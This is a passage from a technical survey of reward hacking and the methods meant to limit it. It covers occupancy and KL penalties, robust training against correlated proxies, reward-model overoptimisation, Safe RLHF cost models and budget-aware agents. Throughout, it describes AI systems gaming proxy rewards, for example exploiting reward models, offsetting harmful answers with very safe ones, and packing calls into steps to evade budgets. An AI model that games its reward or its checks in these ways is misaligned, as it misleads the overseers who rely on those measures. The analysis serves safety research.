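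Penalizing occupancy seems to matter more than using chi-squared divergence instead of KL. The best result in the pandemic task, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited. For a language model that writes a single answer, action and occupancy penalties are the same, so the last column compares only the two divergences. Chi-squared did slightly better there, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results, 0.27.

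Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a real owner doesn't have. The table therefore shows what each method can achieve with ideal tuning. An owner who has to guess the strength should expect worse results.

### Planning for every correlated reward

Laidlaw and colleagues train against one stated reward and add a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead treat every reward with correlation r as possible and look for the policy with the best worst case. This is a robust problem like those with uncertain costs, except that a correlation defines the uncertainty set. On the same scale as before, the worst case is

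G* = r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

The formula comes from writing the true reward, rather than the stated one, as r times the stated reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part uncorrelated with the stated reward. The agent uses some of its divergence to raise the stated reward, which leaves only χ² − G² to affect the unknown part.

The new formula gives the exact fall in true reward, whereas the earlier bound is loose. In the three-plan example, suppose the couriers wedge the fire door once in 10,000 episodes and the robot does so every time. The true reward then falls by 85 standard deviations, but the earlier bound only shows that it falls by at most 193.

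The new formula gives a better estimate of how bad things can get, but the two formulas guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies. Setting either one to zero and rearranging gives G² = (1 − r²) · χ².

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same tasks, again with five seeds. The worst-case scores use the rescaled rewards and leave out states the base policy never visits. The true rewards are on their original scale, as in the previous table. However, the base policies' results differ between the two papers (in the traffic task, −1,004 in this table and −2,280 in the previous one), so the methods are best compared within each table.

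| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79,700 | 15.97 |
| True reward, occupancy penalty | −666 | −12.84 | −49,700 | 16.51 |
| True reward, worst-case training | −750 | −11.01 | −48,200 | 16.32 |
| Worst-case score, occupancy penalty | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.84 |
| Worst-case score, worst-case training | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 |

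Worst-case training greatly improved the worst-case score. The resulting policies earned more true reward in the pandemic and glucose tasks and less in the traffic and language tasks. Part of the gain in worst-case score came from better estimates of the density ratio. When Liu and colleagues trained the older method's second network as thoroughly as their own, the older method's worst-case score in the glucose task improved from −27.5 to −8.8.

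Every trained agent in the table has a negative worst-case score. The base policy scores exactly zero because every reward in the set averages zero under it, so by this measure each trained agent is worse than the base policy. A perfect optimizer would never score below zero, since it could copy the base policy. The negative scores must therefore come from imperfect training, errors in the estimated density ratios, or both.

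The method also depends heavily on r, which the owner has to guess. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Only 13 of the 36 agents earned more true reward than the base policy. The other 23 count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In the traffic task, only the agents trained with r set to 0.3 or 0.4 beat the base policy.

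The researchers say they chose r by the worst-case score, which an owner can estimate without knowing the true reward. All the chosen values beat the base policy. In the tomato task, though, an r of 0.2 had a better reported score than the chosen 0.4, so the rule doesn't fully explain the choice.

They also suggest estimating r from a sample in which the true reward is known. This could fail for rare harms. If the couriers wedge the fire door once in 10,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no such episode. The stated and true rewards would then agree perfectly in that sample, and the owner would estimate r as 1 when it is 0.40.

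A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst-case scores became positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But these scores account only for features in the stated reward. When Liu and colleagues also included features from the true reward, such as political cost, the worst-case scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the method no longer guaranteed an improvement if the designer had left a feature out of the stated reward.

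### Hidden objectives that the experimenter wrote

To score an agent on a hidden objective, the experimenter has to program that objective, so it can include only harms that somebody has thought of and that the simulator can represent. For example, the political cost of a lockdown is a single term that the designers removed from the stated reward. A harm omitted from a real objective could be much rarer and more severe, or could depend on something that the simulator doesn't model.

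The true reward may be flawed too. In the language task, Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an agent on the larger reward model because they had found that enough optimization could exploit it as well. In Video Pinball, the experimenter sets the size of the penalty for trapping the ball, so the severity of the failure partly depends on that choice.

These experiments can still show that a method fails, since an agent that exploits a mild omission is unlikely to cope with a worse one. Success is weaker evidence that a method works, because the hidden harm may have been unusually easy to avoid.

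None of the five papers tests both a CMDP solver and a quantilizer on the same task with a hidden cost. Carey tests quantilizers but sets no cost budget. Mani et al. and Mankowitz et al. set cost budgets but include no hidden cost. The other two papers penalize divergence from a base policy, which doesn't cap the density ratio as a quantilizer does.

The pandemic simulator would suit such a comparison. A CMDP solver could receive a budget for infections, and a quantilizer could choose among recorded lockdown policies. The experimenter could score both on political cost and vary how often the recorded policies incur it. The three-plan example suggests that the quantilizer would do better than the solver when the recorded policies rarely incur political cost, and that its advantage would shrink as they incurred it more often.

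## Experiments with language models and agents

The formulas for the delivery robot also apply to a language model that answers questions. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and an episode is one answer or, for an agent that uses tools, one complete task. But nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers base the reward on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

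Maximizing these scores alone tends to make a model less fluent and more repetitive. Researchers therefore added a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model, a penalty that Korbak and colleagues trace to 2017 work on "conservative fine-tuning". Here, the initial model is the base policy and the reward model supplies the stated reward.

### When a higher score stops helping

Testing how far a reward model can be trusted requires the true reward, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The language model then optimized a smaller model's score while the researchers tracked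 the gold score as the true objective.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The improvement in the gold score closely followed

- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning
- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model's size and amount of training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws (about six nats), then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 draws (about ten nats).

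Each curve has a single peak. The share of the peak improvement that remains at other divergences doesn't depend on α or β:

| KL divergence compared with the peak | Improvement left, reinforcement learning | Improvement left, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% | 75% |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | None |
| 7.4 times | None | Worse than the initial model |

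A KL budget a quarter of the best size therefore loses less than one four times the best size. But the owner can find the best size only by measuring the true objective.

In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the small model's score at any given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Giving the small model more parameters or more data helped more, since the gold score then reached a higher peak, although the small model learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

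If the small model's errors were normally distributed and independent of the answers' true quality, the gold score would have kept rising, but more slowly than the small model's score. The gold score's fall shows that at least one of these assumptions was false. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and Laidlaw and colleagues found in their language task that enough optimization could exploit the larger model too.

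*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and fits the reinforcement learning curve to them. It took the true objective to be how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length, which such training tends to exaggerate, didn't prevent the decline in this objective and may have made it worse.

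*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) reports experiments in which optimizing conservatively against several reward models at once, together with a small KL penalty, prevented over-optimization without reducing performance. This method resembles planning for a list of possible cost functions and has the same weakness, because it can't help with an error that all the models share.

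### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

If a reward is a good guide only up to a point, one can train the model to reach that point and stop. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two rewards, one for how closely the model's wording matched the real next line and one for whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true objective was an average of other measures of text quality and variety, which the model never trained on.

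Training on either reward alone first raised the true objective and then lowered it. The researchers call the turning point the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of reward values differs from the two separate turning points. The researchers found this pair by fitting a surface to the data from ten runs and taking its highest point.

They then solved a CMDP that swaps the usual roles:

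maximize −KL(π from the initial model) subject to E[r₁] ≥ θ₁ and E[r₂] ≥ θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two targets. This is a satisficer with an outside standard of normal behaviour, because it chooses the acceptable policy closest to the initial model. With a single reward, the solution is the exponentially tilted policy again, and the Lagrange multiplier equals 1/β.

A second version requires both rewards to equal their targets. Its multipliers can become negative, which pushes a reward back down when it exceeds its target. By the end of training, this version scored slightly better than the one with minimum values, where the intent reward drifted above its target. Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights and a limit on KL divergence. The version with exact targets also stayed more stable than ordinary training when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower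 gave worse results.

However, the targets come from the true objective, which an owner usually lacks. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this. Their less compute-intensive variant searches for the targets during a single run, but it still requires evaluating the true objective from time to time. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model and also needs a gold model to find the target. A developer could pay people to rate answers at intervals, which would reveal a fall in average quality but would probably miss a harm that occurs in one answer out of 100,000.

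### A cost model learned from people

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a cost model for harm, separate from the reward model for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged whether each answer was safe in 14 categories, then ranked answers by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set the zero point, so that harmful answers should have a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

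The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they relaxed the limit to an average,

maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ −m,

where m is an adjustable margin. They also kept a KL penalty and adjusted the Lagrange multiplier during training. In GPT-4's judgement, this balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

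In the experiment, researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an open model that often gave harmful answers, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added them to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful.

Human judgement serves better as the true objective than a second reward model does. But the evaluation prompts covered the same 14 categories that the crowdworkers used to label the training data. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to avoid harms that people have named, but it is little evidence about whether a model would avoid harms missing from the list.

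The negative costs also weaken the average limit, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose nine safe answers have a cost of −1 each and one harmful answer has a cost of 9. The average is zero, so with no margin the model meets its limit. If costs were never negative, Markov's inequality would bound how often a large cost could occur, but that bound doesn't apply here. A model could even comply by making its harmless answers more emphatically harmless, without improving the harmful ones.

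On test data, the cost model identified the more harmful of two answers about three times out of four, and it correctly classified between 85% and 96% of single answers as safe or harmful. These figures describe answers in the dataset, but training favours answers with a high reward and a low estimated cost. This selects for underestimated costs, as the robot's choice among twenty routes did. Dai and colleagues corrected some of these errors by collecting labels for new answers in each round, which works as long as the crowdworkers recognize the harm.

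### High confidence in a learned cost

Safe RLHF aims for its limit but doesn't guarantee that the final model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test. They divide the prompts into two sets and train on the first with a deliberately pessimistic cost limit. They then run the trained model on the second set and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost,

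average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √(number of prompts),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model at all.

Suppose the limit is zero and the model's costs on 1,000 prompts have a standard deviation of 2. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.104 above the average. A model with an average cost of −0.2 passes, while one with an average of −0.1 fails, even though its true average may well be within the limit. The probability of releasing a model whose true average is above the limit is at most 5%, apart from a small error because the t-test assumes normally distributed averages. Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that the method produced safe models with high probability.

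"Safe" here means that the learned cost model assigns the answers a low average cost. Testing on more prompts makes the estimate of this average more precise, but it doesn't make the cost model match human judgement better. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test.

Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. The training loss then depends only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish that zero is the boundary between safe and harmful answers, and somebody has to calibrate the cost limit separately.

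*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods, RAD and SafeDPO. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which should prevent safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier. All of these methods still depend on the quality of the cost signal.

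Gao and colleagues' design would be a good way to test how much optimization a learned cost model can withstand. A large gold cost model could label answers to train smaller cost models, and a language model could then train under a budget on a small model's cost. If the gold cost rose above the budget while the small model's cost stayed below it, that point in training would mark the limit.

### Agents that adapt to a budget

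Unlike the experiments described so far, which concern single answers, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) set budgets for complete tasks in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to use simulated apps, and on a simple grid world. The budget limits steps, calls to the apps, or tokens. After every turn, the agent receives a message with its remaining budget, which works like adding that budget to the state of an MDP.

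Lamb and colleagues reject a limit on average cost for two reasons. First, an agent can offset exceeding a tight budget by staying well under a generous one. If half of its tasks have a budget of 10 steps and half a budget of 30, an agent that always takes 15 steps is below the average budget of 20 but exceeds every 10-step budget. Second, even with a single budget, an agent can meet an average limit while often exceeding the budget, as the lift robot did. They therefore use a separate chance constraint for each budget, which allows the agent to exceed it on at most 5% of the tasks with that budget.

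Their method, called Dual, combines two penalties. Let B be the budget, C the amount spent, and R the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An attempt within budget scores R. An attempt over budget scores

R − ½ · min(C/B − 1, 1) − Λ.

The middle term grows with the size of the overspend. Λ is a Lagrange multiplier that depends on how often the agent has recently exceeded that particular budget, and it is capped at ½.

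Both penalties are necessary because of how the agent learns. It makes eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight go over budget, Λ lowers every score equally and doesn't affect which attempts are favoured, but the middle term still favours an attempt that took 11 steps over one that took 19. If only some go over budget, Λ clearly separates them from the rest, even when the overrun is small. The middle term also discourages large overruns, which a chance constraint alone would allow.

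For the larger model, each update changes Λ by 0.06 times the difference between the actual share of overspending and 5%. If every attempt overspends, Λ reaches its maximum after nine updates. If no attempt overspends after that, Λ takes 167 updates to return to zero, more than the 120 in the whole training run. The agent therefore faces a high penalty for overspending long after it has learned to comply.

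Lamb and colleagues measured how many tasks each agent solved within budget and compared this with the best method at each budget. On average, Dual was 2.9 percentage points behind the best method. The gap was 7.5 points using only Λ, with a higher maximum, and 14.0 points using only the size of the overspend. A much simpler rule, which gives zero for any attempt over budget, was 3.3 points behind. Most comparisons rely on a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

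Dual's scoring makes sense when the budget limits steps but would be dangerous if it limited harm. With Λ at its maximum, an agent that succeeds in 12 steps on a budget of 10 scores 0.4, while an agent that stays within budget and fails scores zero. Training therefore encourages the agent to exceed its budget when it can't succeed otherwise. The researchers chose the maximum so that an overspending success never scores below a failure within budget. A stricter rule, which gives −1 for any overspending, generally led to the best compliance with the budget but was 6.0 points behind the best method in tasks solved.

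Because of the maximum, Dual also can't guarantee the 5% limit, so Lamb and colleagues recommend adding a cutoff wherever the budget is strict. A cutoff is easy to build for steps or tokens because a computer can count them as they occur, but harm may become visible only after the agent has finished.

An agent can also meet a step budget by doing more in each step, which the budget doesn't count. The prompt told the agents that they could put several app calls into one step. With a budget of 10 steps, agents trained under budgets made up to about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about one for an agent trained only to succeed. In the grid world, agents could save turns by making several moves without checking the results in between. This is usually harmless in a simulator, but a tight step budget could give a real agent a reason to check its work less often.

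Lamb and colleagues took some of their scoring rules from published recipes for large language models. The rule that gives −1 for exceeding the budget by any amount comes from Kimi K3, and a rule that penalizes resource use from the first step comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Such rules limit computing effort rather than harm, because an agent can delete an important file with one call and very few tokens.

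### Training without a KL penalty

Current papers differ on the KL penalty. The high-confidence version of Safe RLHF keeps a limit on KL divergence from the initial model, but Lamb and colleagues' recipe for agents has no KL term and relies on clipping, a technique from the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm.

Clipping applies to each token separately. The algorithm divides the new policy's probability for a token by its probability under the recent policy that produced the training data. Raising this ratio above 1.2 for a token in a successful attempt, or lowering it below 0.8 for a token in a poor one, brings no further benefit. This discourages large changes in one update, but the recent policy moves with the agent, as the trust region does in CPO. Lamb and colleagues trained their larger model for 120 updates. If each update made a token 20% more likely, a token that the initial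 model chose once in a million times could become almost certain after 76 updates.

PPO's clipping has some indirect effect on the total divergence. Gao and colleagues, who also left out the KL penalty in most of their experiments, note that clipping restrains each update, so the model moves away from its initial version much more slowly. Clipping also seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they don't know why. But slower movement doesn't bound the total divergence, so the guarantees for KL budgets and quantilizers don't apply.

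Adding a KL penalty back wouldn't be enough for long tasks, because a penalty with a fixed coefficient lets the total divergence grow with the length of the task. Suppose a trained agent diverges by 0.001 nats per token. This adds up to half a nat over a 500-token answer, and to 1,000 nats over a task with 1,000 steps of 1,000 tokens each. That is more than the 693 nats that were enough for the 1,000-bit switch in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

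A fixed total budget has the opposite problem. Ten nats spread evenly over a million tokens can raise a token's probability from 50% to only about 50.2%. But the agent can still save all ten nats for a single rare action, like the robot with 1,000 parcels. As tasks get longer, a fixed budget therefore allows less learning at each step without further limiting a single harmful action.

Learned cost models also become less reliable over long tasks, because small errors at each step can add up. Safe RLHF covers only single answers, and Dai and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. Scoring each step separately would miss harms that arise from a combination of steps, such as sending a stranger a password one harmless-looking part at a time. To catch these harms, the cost model would have to judge the whole task, and people would have to read thousands of steps to label each example.
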